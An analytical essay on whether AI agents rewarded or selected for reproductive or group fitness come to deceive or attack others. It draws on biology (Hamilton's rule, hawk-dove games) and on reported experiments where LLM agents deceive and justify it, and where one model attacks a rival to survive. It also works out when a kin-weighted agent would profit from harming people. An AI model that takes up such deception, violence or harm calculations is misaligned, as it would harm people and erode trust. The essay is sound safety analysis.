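# Whether optimising reproductive or group fitness leads AI systems toward deception or violence

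## What it means for an AI system to optimise fitness

In biology, fitness is the number of copies or descendants that a type of organism leaves. Researchers have applied the idea to artificial agents by rewarding them for surviving and multiplying, instructing them to spread, or keeping and copying whichever agents do best. The worry is that an agent might do well on such a measure by deceiving or attacking others, particularly those whose success does not count towards its own score. Natural selection gives some grounds for this worry. It produced parental care, but also cuckoos, which trick other birds into raising their young by laying eggs that look like the other birds' own.

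Fitness is attractive as an objective mostly because it is simple. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical reward, a designer normally has to write a reward for each task, and the agent stops improving once it has mastered that task. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) argue in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* that evolution avoided this problem. Organisms that became better at surviving set new problems for their competitors, which adapted or died out, and this process produced human intelligence and a good deal of stable cooperation. Survival and copying also look easy to score, since a simulator can count which agents are alive at each step. Rosseau and colleagues leave open how their agents should raise the count, and they predict no particular strategy beyond maximising genetic fitness. This openness makes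 the objective general, but it could also lead to harmful behaviour, because feeding one's offspring and killing a competitor for its food can both raise the count.

It is less obvious what fitness should measure when the agents are software. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing resource that humans allocate to its descendants. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead defines fitness as an agent's rate of completing tasks, so an agent could have high fitness without ever copying itself. A result about fitness in one study therefore can't be assumed to hold in another without checking how each defines the term.

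### Reward, instruction and selection

Fitness can be an AI system's reward, an instruction given to it or a criterion for selecting it, and it is easy to confuse the three.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, used fitness as a reward. Their agents live on a grid, where they gather food, fight and reproduce. At every time step, an agent receives a reward equal to the number of living agents that carry its genes, including itself, with partial matches counting in part (a weighting taken from the biological idea of inclusive fitness). When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes likely to live on after it. In the simpler of two worlds, each of five founders carries a single gene of its own and offspring are exact copies, so another agent counts either in full or not at all. The learning algorithm adjusts the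 neural networks that control the agents to favour behaviour that brought more reward. Rosseau and colleagues propose a variant that gives one point for every birth and deducts one for every death, again weighted by genetic similarity, but they had not yet tested it.

Instructing an AI system to optimise fitness, by contrast, involves no training. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a society of hunter-gatherers in which a large language model (LLM) made each agent's decisions. Each agent's prompt defines its "ultimate success metric" as how common its family's genes are when the simulation ends. The prompt also assigns a moral type, describing selfish agents as willing to lie, steal, manipulate or fight, and universally moral agents as never robbing or fighting anyone. All the agents have the same fitness goal, but the rest of the prompt largely determines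 how they pursue it, so a lie by a selfish agent is poor evidence that the goal of spreading genes leads to lying.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the agents knew nothing about fitness. Twenty agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. The researchers deleted any agent whose balance fell below zero and replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent learned the payment rule or that it could go bankrupt,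 and none remembered earlier rounds. Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when wrong answers cost money, and fell from 37% to 10% when tokens did. Because the agents did not know they were competing, they could not have schemed to win, so the change must have come from which prompts the researchers copied and how the rewording altered them.

Abrantes and colleagues also used their count as a selection criterion, so selection can be compared directly with reward training. In the five-founder world they ran an evolution strategy, an algorithm that tries random variations of a network, scores each by the size of the family it leaves, and shifts towards the better-scoring ones. The agents themselves receive no reward. The resulting families formed a line and swept diagonally across the map, which works well when no other families are around, since each tile has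 time to refill with food. When the researchers put the two best of these families into one world with the two best reward-trained families, the reward-trained families quickly drove them extinct. The contest was somewhat lopsided because this evolution strategy is not meant for settings where the other agents keep learning, so the result doesn't prove that rewards generally produce more dangerous agents than selection does, but the two methods clearly produced different agents from the same score.

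### Success, deception and violence

Relative fitness is success measured against competitors, so a rival's loss counts as a gain. The arithmetic market partly used relative fitness, because an agent had to place in the top five to become a parent, although bankruptcy depended only on its own balance. Group fitness is the success of a group as a whole, and a designer can use it to reward the members or to choose among groups. In team-based reinforcement learning, as Abrantes and colleagues describe it, all members of a team receive the same reward, and they cooperate fully with one another but not at all with outsiders.

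An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by selection. A stable strategy can still leave everyone worse off than some unstable one would. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies LLM agents that revise their own behaviour through repeated competition. Based on experiments with six LLM agents in 50 scenarios, it describes deception itself as evolutionarily stable. This is true in the strict sense only if a few honest agents introduced among the deceivers would fail to spread.

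Deception here means causing another to hold or act on a false belief to one's own advantage, whether or not one intends to. A cuckoo's egg, for example, resembles the host's because hosts threw out the eggs that did not. Intentional deception also requires the deceiver to represent what the other party believes and choose an act because it will give that party a false belief. Selection can produce unintended deception in software too. Harris analyses a model in which deception spreads alongside genuine capability if fooling human evaluators adds to the resources a program's descendants receive, and he treats the programs as mechanisms throughout. It is less clear whether deception by LLM agents is intended. The agents in *Evolving Deception* increasingly justify or play down their own deceptive acts, which suggests that they represent those acts somehow, but a model's explanation of an act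 is weak evidence that it planned the act.

Violence means harming or removing another agent by force, which in a simulation means attacking its resources, health or existence. Simulations differ in how much harm an attack does and in what the attacker gains or loses. In the grid world of Abrantes and colleagues, an attack removes one health point, and a killer collects half of its victim's food. In the hunter-gatherer simulation, robbery transfers health to the robber, whereas fighting injures the victim and the attacker loses a health point and gains nothing. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents an attack that kills outright and transfers the victim's energy to the attacker.

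Their experiment is also a useful contrast because they gave the agents no goal of survival or reproduction, only a description of the environment and the available actions. They then placed two agents with little energy side by side in a world without food. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two of Google's Gemini models in half of them, while the other five models never attacked. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack," which was violent but honest. Since some models attack without a fitness objective, an experiment testing whether the objective causes attacks needs a comparison group without one.

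### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris derives it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here z is the value of the trait, f is fitness, and a bar marks a population average. For each type n, sₙ is the share of the new generation that descends from it, and z′ₙ is the average trait value among its offspring. The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with relative fitness plus a transmission term. The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term covers any change to the trait during copying, caused by, for example, a mutation or the rewording of a prompt.

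In an example with invented numbers, four agents differ in how many times they attack per ten encounters, and copies of the most aggressive agent attack less often than their parent.

| Agent | Attacks (z) | Copies left (f) | Relative fitness (f/f̄) | Attacks by each copy (z′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The parents average 3 attacks and 2 copies each. The average of each agent's attacks times its relative fitness is (0 + 1 + 4 + 12)/4 = 4.25. Subtracting average attacks times average relative fitness, 3 × 1, leaves a covariance of 1.25. Agent D produced four of the eight copies, and each of those four makes 2 fewer attacks than D, so the transmission term is ½ × (−2) = −1. The average should therefore rise by 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. A direct count confirms this, since the eight copies make 0 + 2 + 8 + 16 =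 26 attacks, or 3.25 each. With faithful copying, the average would have risen to 4.25.

The calculation gives the same result whatever the reason attacks and copies go together. D may have been copied because attacking won it food, or because of some other trait that happens to accompany aggression. The token market of Pilgrim and colleagues is a real example of the second case. Agents that wrote more got more answers right (accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents), so a charge on tokens also selected against accuracy, even though no rule penalised it. Another market could select against honesty in the same way if honest answers took longer to produce.

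In a third condition of the same experiment, which bears on the transmission term, the researchers deleted two agents per round at random and chose parents at random, so only the rewording of prompts could push the average consistently in one direction. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the model that rewords the prompts may still tend to make them more careful without any selection. Without this control, someone who compared the population only before and after could credit selection with a change that rewording caused.

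### Why selected creatures need not pursue fitness

Nothing in the equation requires an agent to want copies of itself, and humans are the best-known example of creatures that selection shaped for reproduction without making reproduction their aim. Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, illustrates this by imagining an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a calculating faculty that served reproduction at least as well, without making the person less attractive to partners. A creature whose aim was to spread its genes would accept. Most people would refuse, and not because they had estimated the effect on their number of grandchildren. He also imagines an offer to die today and leave behind a machine that used the person's atoms to multiply their genes, which hardly anyone would want. Even when people love their children, which is where human motives come closest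 to fitness, they love the children themselves rather than their DNA.

Abrantes and colleagues describe how such a gap arises. Evolution works across generations, partly by setting what an animal finds pleasant or painful, and the animal learns within its lifetime to get more of what it finds pleasant. Animals came to seek sweet food and sex because these were associated with reproductive success in ancestral conditions. But every evolving population changes the conditions for the others, and inherited rewards lag behind those changes. For example, sex is still rewarding when contraception prevents it from producing offspring.

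A defender of the fitness view can accept all of this and still argue that the difference seldom matters. Biologists have usefully modelled how animals forage, mate and care for their young by treating them as if they maximised fitness, without supposing that any animal has that goal. Selection has presumably made the easy improvements already, so no small change to human psychology would give a person many more descendants. People do mostly care about having children, and human intelligence has made the species enormously numerous. If AI agents went the same way, an agent selected for leaving copies would attack in situations where attacking had led to more copies, even if its own motive was something else.

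This seems right for conditions like those in which the selection took place, but it is much weaker for new conditions. The human case counts against it there, because birth rates have fallen below replacement in many of the countries where food and medicine are most plentiful. A creature that pursued fitness itself would have used that plenty to have more offspring. It would also look for ways to make more copies of itself that none of its ancestors had tried, including deceptive ones, while a creature that was merely selected for fitness acts on the habits that worked before and on whatever other goals it has.

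AI designers can narrow the gap by rewarding the agent directly for fitness, which evolution could not do. This does not guarantee that the agent will pursue fitness. Training on a reward reinforces the behaviour that earned it, so a network might learn habits, such as eating food and attacking strangers, without aiming to maximise the number of copies. An LLM that reads the goal in its prompt and reasons about how to reach it is more clearly pursuing that goal, to the extent that it follows the prompt.

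Evidence about selected agents must therefore be kept separate from evidence about agents that pursue fitness. The arithmetic market can show which traits spread under a payment rule, but not whether an agent that knew about bankruptcy would cheat to avoid it. If an LLM lies after reading that it should spread its genes, that shows what the model infers from the goal, but not whether liars would leave more copies. The hunter-gatherer simulation provides both kinds of evidence because offspring inherit their parent's moral type. A selfish agent's decision to rob its neighbour mostly reflects the prompt, while the survival of a type to the end of a run reflects selection. The selfish type survived least often of the four, in only 4 of the 20 runs by Zhou and colleagues.

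## Rewarding an agent for the success of its relatives

Several of the fitness objectives described so far reward an agent for the success of other agents, in proportion to how similar they are to it. Biologists use the same weighting to explain why animals make sacrifices for their kin. This gives the agent an obvious reason to help its close relatives. How it would treat everyone else is less obvious, but the original biological theory covers that too.

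### Hamilton's rule

A bird that gives an alarm call warns its neighbours but makes itself easier for the predator to notice. Such calls would be puzzling if selection favoured only traits that benefit their bearer. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, offered a solution. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, so a gene for calling can spread through the neighbours that the call saves. He measured relatedness, r, as the expected share of genes that a relative has inherited from the same ancestors. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 0 for strangers. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a costly act of help when

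r × b > c

where b is the number of extra offspring that the recipient has because of the help, and c is the number that the helper gives up. The benefit to a sibling must therefore be more than twice the cost, and the benefit to a cousin more than eight times the cost.

The same reasoning applies to harmful behaviour. Taking food from a relative helps the taker's own copy of a gene but harms any copy the victim carries, so selection favours taking only if the taker gains more than r times what the victim loses. If an animal can use only a quarter of what it steals, selection favours stealing from cousins but not from siblings. Hamilton concluded that a gene benefits when its carrier deprives many distant relatives for a small advantage. For strangers r is zero, so selection favours taking whenever the taker gains anything.

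Hamilton's theory guarantees less when individuals can harm one another. He proved that selection always raises a population's average inclusive fitness when individuals only help one another. When they can also do harm, he could show only that each step of selection starts toward a higher average, and the step might overshoot and leave the average lower. He also assumed that an effect's size does not depend on the victim's condition, which may be true of some thefts that go unnoticed but is less plausible for open contests.

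Animals that follow the rule have to treat relatives differently from strangers, and Hamilton (1964) argued in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* that selection would favour the ability to tell them apart. For example, herring gulls accept strange chicks placed among their own in the first two or three days after hatching. By the end of the first week, when chicks are more likely to wander into the wrong nest, the gulls drive strange chicks away. Hamilton also expected animals to fight unfamiliar-looking rivals more fiercely than familiar-looking ones, although he admitted that his evidence for this was thin.

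### Turning relatedness into a reward

Rosseau and colleagues turned this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning. Each agent has an artificial genotype, which is a list of n genes, each represented by a whole number. The similarity h of two agents is the share of positions at which their genes match. For example, [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0] match at three positions out of four, so h = 3/4. The genes have no effect on what an agent can do. They only determine how much other agents' success counts in its reward:

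inclusive reward of agent i = Pᵢ + Σ h(i, j) Pⱼ

Here P is an agent's individual payoff, and the sum runs over all the other agents j.

This reward differs slightly from Hamilton's inclusive fitness, which counts only the help and harm that an individual causes. The reward counts everything that happens to each agent, whoever causes it. The two still favour the same choices, because an agent can't influence the extra part of the sum.

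A more important difference is that h counts any match between genes, including matches by chance, whereas Hamilton's r counts only genes inherited from shared ancestors. The number of variants per gene therefore affects how well agents treat outsiders. With two variants, agents with random genotypes match at half of their genes on average, so an agent values a typical stranger's payoff half as much as its own. With ten variants, it would value the stranger's payoff a tenth as much.

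Rosseau and colleagues illustrate the reward with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the general version, a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. With h = 3/4 and invented values of b = 3 and c = 1, the possible results for one player are:

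| Own choice | Other's choice | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Inclusive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who counted only its own payoff would defect, because defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (3 rather than 2) or defects (0 rather than −1). With the inclusive reward, it should cooperate, because cooperating earns more in both cases (3.5 rather than 2.25, and 1.25 rather than 0). Mutual cooperation becomes the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

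Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, whatever the other player does, so it changes the inclusive reward by hb − c. Cooperation therefore increases this reward when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r. If b were only 1.2, the change would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and even these close relatives should defect.

### Two experiments on cooperation

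Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward on Q-learners, simple programs that keep a table of the estimated reward for each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. The agents had a discount factor of 0, so their estimates counted only the reward from the current game.

In the first experiment, 64 agents all played the prisoner's dilemma with one another. Each agent had a different genotype, made up of six genes with two variants each. An agent could tell its opponents apart and learn a separate choice for each, but it could not see their genes or remember what they had done. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was greater than c/b and to defect against the rest, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the researchers rewarded agents only for their own payoffs, every agent defected.

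The experiment confirms that agents can learn the rule from rewards alone, but this is unsurprising because the better choice against each opponent depends only on whether hb is greater than c. Defecting in this game only means refusing to help, and the agents had no way of taking anything from one another, so the experiment can't show whether they would attack agents with a low h.

In the second experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart, so each had to learn one choice for all its games. The researchers arranged 64 agents in eight communities of eight and gave each community one of the eight possible three-gene genotypes. They varied how many of an agent's connections led to other communities but kept the average number of connections at nine. The setup imitates animals that stay near their birthplace and so mostly meet relatives. Agents cooperated more when the communities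 mixed less and when the benefit was large compared with the cost.

When communities mix less, cooperation is worthwhile at a lower benefit. If agents from different communities are a tenth as likely to be connected as agents from the same community, an agent's average neighbour has an h of about 0.75, and cooperation is worthwhile on average once the benefit is about 1.3 times the cost. If community has no effect on connections, the average h falls to about 0.49, and the benefit must be about twice the cost. Limited mixing can also help outsiders, because an agent that can't recognise them treats them as it would treat its average neighbour.

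The inclusive reward led to more cooperation than individual payoffs did. However, some agents cooperated even when rewarded only for their own payoffs, even though defecting always gave them a higher payoff. Some of the cooperation in this experiment may therefore have come from quirks of the learning process rather than from relatedness.

### When taking from others pays

Rosseau and colleagues gave their agents no way to rob one another, but their formula implies when robbery would increase an agent's inclusive reward. If the robber gains g and the victim loses d, the robber's inclusive reward changes by g − hd, so it increases when h < g/d. This is Hamilton's condition for taking from relatives.

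With invented values of g = 2 and d = 5, robbery pays when h is below 0.4. In the population of the first experiment, an agent should therefore rob everyone who shares two or fewer of its six genes and spare everyone who shares three or more. One agent shares none of its genes, six share one and 15 share two, which makes 22 victims among the 63 others. The number of victims depends heavily on how wasteful the robbery is:

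| Gain to robber (g) | Loss to victim (d) | Robbery pays if h is below | Agents worth robbing, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 63 |

In the last row, the victim loses exactly what the robber gains, so an agent should rob everyone except identical copies of itself. Hamilton likewise found that, in animals, selection always favours such transfers unless the victim is a clone.

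If all 64 agents act on the third row, each ends up worse off, because it gains 44 from its 22 robberies but loses 110 to the 22 agents that rob it. Every agent's inclusive reward falls too, since it is a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs. But no agent can raise its reward by giving up robbery on its own. The inclusive reward therefore solves the prisoner's dilemma between close relatives but not between distant ones.

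These calculations treat each robbery as a single event with no later consequences, which suits agents with a discount factor of 0. An agent that planned ahead would also consider retaliation and lost trade. If these reduced the robber's gain by t, robbery would be worthwhile only when g − t > hd. Planning ahead would thus protect only outsiders who can retaliate or have something to trade.

An AI system with this reward might also deal with people, who have no artificial genes to compare. Leaving people out of the sum would in effect give them an h of 0, and the agent would then profit from any theft, even one that gained it little and did great damage. A small positive h would prevent only the most wasteful harms. With h = 0.01, for example, the agent would still increase its reward by destroying 90 units of a person's payoff to gain one unit for itself.

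Even an h of 1 would not fully protect people, because the agent would count a person's payoff equally with its own but would also count the payoffs of its relatives. If it were one of a thousand identical copies, it should take 900 units from a person whenever this gave each copy one unit. Any fixed h provides less protection as the number of copies that benefit grows.

### Indifference and scarcity

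Rosseau and colleagues say their reward creates a range of behaviour from "full adversity" to full cooperation, depending on genetic similarity. This overstates what the formula does. When h = 0, the other agent's payoff drops out of the sum, so the agent neither gains nor loses from it. Since h can't be negative, the reward never makes another agent's loss valuable in itself, so it gives no direct motive for spite, which is harming another at a cost to oneself. They themselves predict elsewhere in the paper that agents that share no genes will be indifferent to one another when resources are plentiful, and that agents that share even one gene will cooperate.

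Indifference can turn into opposition when resources run short, because feeding one agent may then leave less for another. Suppose a unit of food will feed either an identical copy of the agent or another agent with an h of 0.6. Diverting the food to the copy raises the agent's reward by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The agent therefore has a reason to take food even from agents whose success it values, if it can give the food to others it values more. It would have the same reason to kill the less similar agent if this left more food for its copies.

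Rosseau and colleagues expect scarcity to produce alliances more complicated than teams. In their example, agents of type A share 60% of their genes with type B and 60% with type C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. If food is so scarce that cooperation is worthwhile only between agents that share more than half their genes, B and C will probably learn to attack each other, while A has reason to cooperate with both. Type A might mediate between them, or it might help one exterminate the other to keep both from dying out. One of the proposed rewards gives an agent points at each time step for every genotype that still has a living member, equal to the fraction of genes the agent shares with that genotype. Type A would then receive 2.2 points per step with all three types alive, 1.6 if either B or C died out, and 1 if both did. Rosseau and colleagues have left experiments with finite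 resources and evolving populations to future work.

Abrantes and colleagues had already used the same measure of similarity in their 2020 grid world, where food was limited. In the five-founder version, the agents first learned to attack every other agent they met. Once they could reproduce, they met family members more often, and violence within families peaked. It then fell quickly as the agents learned to use a signal of how closely related their neighbours were, sparing relatives but still attacking outsiders. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at this stage, the family became smaller, so the killing helped its genes to spread. The same stages appeared with the standard reward and with a faster-acting version based on the food that relatives collected.

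The researchers also hid the kinship signal from the agents and measured how genetic diversity changed. For roughly the first 100 time steps, diversity was slightly higher when agents could recognise their kin, because fewer of them killed their own relatives. Once the population reached the limit of the food supply, diversity fell faster when agents could recognise their kin, which Abrantes and colleagues attribute to large families cooperating internally and driving out smaller ones. This fits the expectation that recognising relatives harms outsiders more once food is scarce.

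It is hard to say how much of the violence came from the kinship weighting. An attacker lost nothing directly and could gain food, so agents rewarded only for their own food might also have learned to attack. Each family in the five-founder world was in effect an ordinary team. Abrantes and colleagues also built a world with 32 genes and sexual reproduction, where h could take intermediate values. Agents there had to approach one another to mate, but they all started out unrelated, and approaching often led to an attack. Rosseau and colleagues do not think these results clearly demonstrate behaviour beyond that of teams. It is therefore uncertain whether agents with an intermediate h would treat one another as the formula implies when food is short.

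### Weighting tasks and safety instead of genes

Engineers have adapted Hamilton's rule to control groups of robots. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* treats task completion as fitness and defines relatedness as the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own. Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can be greater than 1. If another robot's task is ten times as important, a robot should help even if this sets back its own task by up to ten times as much as it advances the other's.

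In one simulation, two robots had to swap places and would normally have blocked each other. When the robots were equally important, the rule led both to make way. When one was less important, it backed away from its goal and then took the longer detour. Another simulation had eight robots, one with an importance of 1,000,000, another with 1,000 and the rest with 1. The other seven changed course to avoid delaying the most important one, and some moved away from their own goals.

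The paper proves that, if every robot follows the rule and influence between neighbours runs both ways, the group makes progress overall when each robot's progress is weighted by its importance, but it does not guarantee that every robot makes progress. For the most important robot, a neighbour with an importance of 1 has a relatedness of one in a million, so a small gain for itself could justify delaying that neighbour by almost a million times as much. This is the exploitation threshold again, although robots in these simulations lost only time and distance. A repelling force also pushed nearby robots apart regardless of their importance, but it did not guarantee against collisions.

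*Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to safety instead of productivity. A robot's importance rises as it gets closer to breaching a safety limit, such as the edge of its permitted area. Its neighbours should then give up some of their own safety margin to help it. A designer can also give a robot extra importance from the start.

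Here, safety conditions protect robots in addition to Hamilton's rule. Each robot must choose actions that meet the safety conditions of every neighbour it affects, including neighbours with a low relatedness. Butler and colleagues tested this on two simulated agents that had to stay within 0.5 units of the centre of a line, while a formation rule pushed them towards being 1.4 units apart. They gave the second agent a built-in weight 1,000 times that of the first. The first agent's behaviour left the second with a wider range of safe actions, and both stayed within the limit. A low weight can therefore reduce an agent's safety margin without removing its protection, as long as some actions satisfy all the conditions at once.

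The same approach could protect people from an agent that values its relatives' success. No fixed h would suffice if the agent had enough copies, but a designer could forbid certain harms outright and let relatedness influence only the choice among the remaining actions. The designer would have to define those harms precisely, and crossing a boundary is much easier to define than fraud.

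## When harming rivals raises fitness

A thief whose victim can't resist only has to weigh its gain against how much it cares about the victim's loss. But many victims can resist, so the attacker also risks injury. Animals seem to limit this risk. Males of many snake species wrestle over mates without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain such restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, argued that it benefits the individual animal, and their method also shows when restraint breaks down.

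### The hawk-dove game

Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between five fighting strategies. The better-known hawk-dove game is a later simplification with only two strategies, as Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023) explain in *Half a century of evolutionary games*. In this game, two animals compete for a prize worth V in fitness. A hawk always fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk and splits the prize with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its fitness by C.

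With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the average payoffs are:

| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (4 − 10)/2 = −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 4/2 = 2 |

A lone hawk among doves earns 4 per meeting while the doves earn 2, so hawks spread. A lone dove among hawks earns nothing, but the hawks lose 3 per meeting, so doves spread. If h is the share of hawks, a hawk earns −3h + 4(1 − h) on average and a dove earns 2(1 − h). These averages are equal when h = 0.4, so the population settles at 40% hawks. For any prize V smaller than the cost C, the stable share of hawks is V/C.

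Two hawks then meet 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and every animal averages 1.2 per meeting. If all were doves, each would average 2. Fighting accounts for the 0.8 difference, since a fight lowers each participant's payoff by 5 on average and 0.16 × 5 = 0.8.

More dangerous fights make everyone better off in this game. If the injury cost rises to 20, only 20% of animals are hawks, fights occur in 4% of meetings, and the average payoff rises to 1.6. A richer prize can make everyone worse off. If the prize doubles to 8 while the cost stays at 10, fights occur in 64% of meetings and the average payoff falls to 0.8. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) proves that a higher injury cost always raises the stable payoff, and that a richer prize lowers it once the prize is worth more than half the cost.

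These results assume that the level of aggression has adjusted to current conditions. Trimmer and colleagues point out that 40% hawks could mean that 40% of animals always fight, that every animal fights 40% of the time, or that every animal judges the stakes and decides whether to fight. The difference matters when conditions change suddenly. If the prize then falls from 4 to 2, animals that always fight lose 0.4 per meeting, while animals that never fight gain 0.6. If every animal instead keeps fighting 40% of the time, they average 0.2. If they judge the new stakes correctly, they fight 20% of the time and average 0.8. AI agents that had learned a fixed level of aggression could likewise keep fighting in a new setting where it no longer benefited them.

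### When fighting is worth the risk

If the prize is larger than the loss from injury, the balance between hawks and doves disappears. With a prize of 12 and an injury loss of 10, a hawk that meets another hawk averages 1, which is better than the 0 it would get by giving way. Against a dove it gets 12, instead of the 6 it would get by acting as a dove. Every animal should therefore fight at every meeting, and each averages 1, although each would average 6 if all were doves. As in the prisoner's dilemma, no animal can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

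It is easy to design software in which attacking a rival does little harm to the attacker. Attackers in the grid world of Abrantes and colleagues risked no injury from their own attacks, and an operator might restore a damaged agent from a copy, which isn't possible for an animal.

Poverty could make fighting either more or less attractive. *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* adds each player's current wealth to the hawk-dove game, and below a certain level of wealth the dove strategy does better, even when the prize is worth more than the loss from a fight. Presumably this is because losing a fight could ruin a poor player. But it holds only if poor players can survive without the prize, since an agent that would otherwise starve loses little more by fighting for it.

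Unequal strength also weakens the deterrent. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* uses a version of the game in which the stronger animal is more likely to win. If an animal fighting a hawk wins V with probability p and otherwise loses C, it gains pV − (1 − p)C on average, which is better than giving way when p is greater than C/(V + C). With V = 4 and C = 10, the animal should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 71%. Its weaker opponent does best to give way, so the strong animal may take every prize without fighting. A low rate of fighting is therefore poor evidence that nobody is being exploited.

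### Retaliation and repeated meetings

A hawk attacks regardless of what its opponent does, and a dove never fights back. The original simulations by Maynard Smith and Price allowed subtler behaviour. Each contest was a series of moves, and at each move an animal could use a safe tactic, use a dangerous tactic or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for being seriously injured, with smaller adjustments for scratches and for time saved.

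"Mouse" fought only safely and fled from danger. "Hawk" always fought dangerously. "Bully" attacked opponents but fled if they kept fighting back, and "Retaliator" fought safely unless attacked. "Prober-Retaliator" behaved similarly but occasionally tried an unprovoked attack, and pressed on if the opponent didn't respond. The researchers ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. A strategy's average score against one type of opponent shows how it would do in a population made up almost entirely of that type:

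| Strategy | Score among Hawks | Score among Retaliators |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 26.9 |

Mouse and Bully both outscore Hawk among Hawks, so a population of Hawks is unstable. Among Retaliators, no strategy does better than Retaliator, and Hawk does worst. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that selection on individuals favours limited fighting, because Hawks suffer from retaliation and because an animal that retreats unhurt can try again later.

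Retaliation is less secure than they claimed, though. Mouse does as well as Retaliator against Retaliators, and the two also do equally well against Mice. Retaliator is therefore not strictly an evolutionarily stable strategy under their own formal definition, and Mice could become common by chance. The same problem appears if retaliators join the hawk-dove game with a prize of 4 and a cost of 10. Retaliators and doves earn an average of 2 among themselves, while a lone hawk loses an average of 3 when it meets a retaliator. But once doves make up more than 5/7 of the population, a hawk meets them often enough to earn more than 2 on average, and hawks can spread.

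A few retaliators would also struggle to spread in the usual mix of 40% hawks and 60% doves, where their average payoff would be 0 and everyone else's would be 1.2. This agrees with *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes*, which gives a mixture of hawks and doves as the stable outcome of the three-strategy game but notes that behavioural mistakes might change that outcome.

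Maynard Smith and Price identified two changes that would make Hawk the best strategy in their simulation. One was to raise the chance that a dangerous move causes injury from 10% to 90%, which favours striking first because the victim can rarely respond. The other was to make retreating unhurt reduce fitness as much as a serious injury, as in a species whose members fight only once and can't breed if they lose.

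Their animals had no memory of earlier contests. Memory gives an animal another reason for restraint, because an attack may spoil its future dealings with the victim. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly over a prize worth 4, and after each meeting they have a probability w of meeting again. They share the prize equally until one attacks, after which the victim fights at every later meeting. The attacker gains 4 once and then does best to give way, earning nothing. Continued sharing would earn it 2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w), so sharing is better when w is greater than 1/2.

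A killer never meets its victim again, so only third parties can punish it. In *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, Johnstone (2001) extends the hawk-dove game to bystanders who watch a contest and change how they treat the contestants. Bystanders who join forces against attackers would discourage violence. But if they give way to whoever won the last fight, a victory is worth more than the immediate prize, and fighting becomes more attractive.

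### How relative fitness rewards spite

In all of these games, an animal harms its rival to get the prize and gains nothing from the injury itself. This changes if the reward depends on relative fitness. Suppose that each of n agents receives its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others:

reward of agent i = Pᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σ Pⱼ

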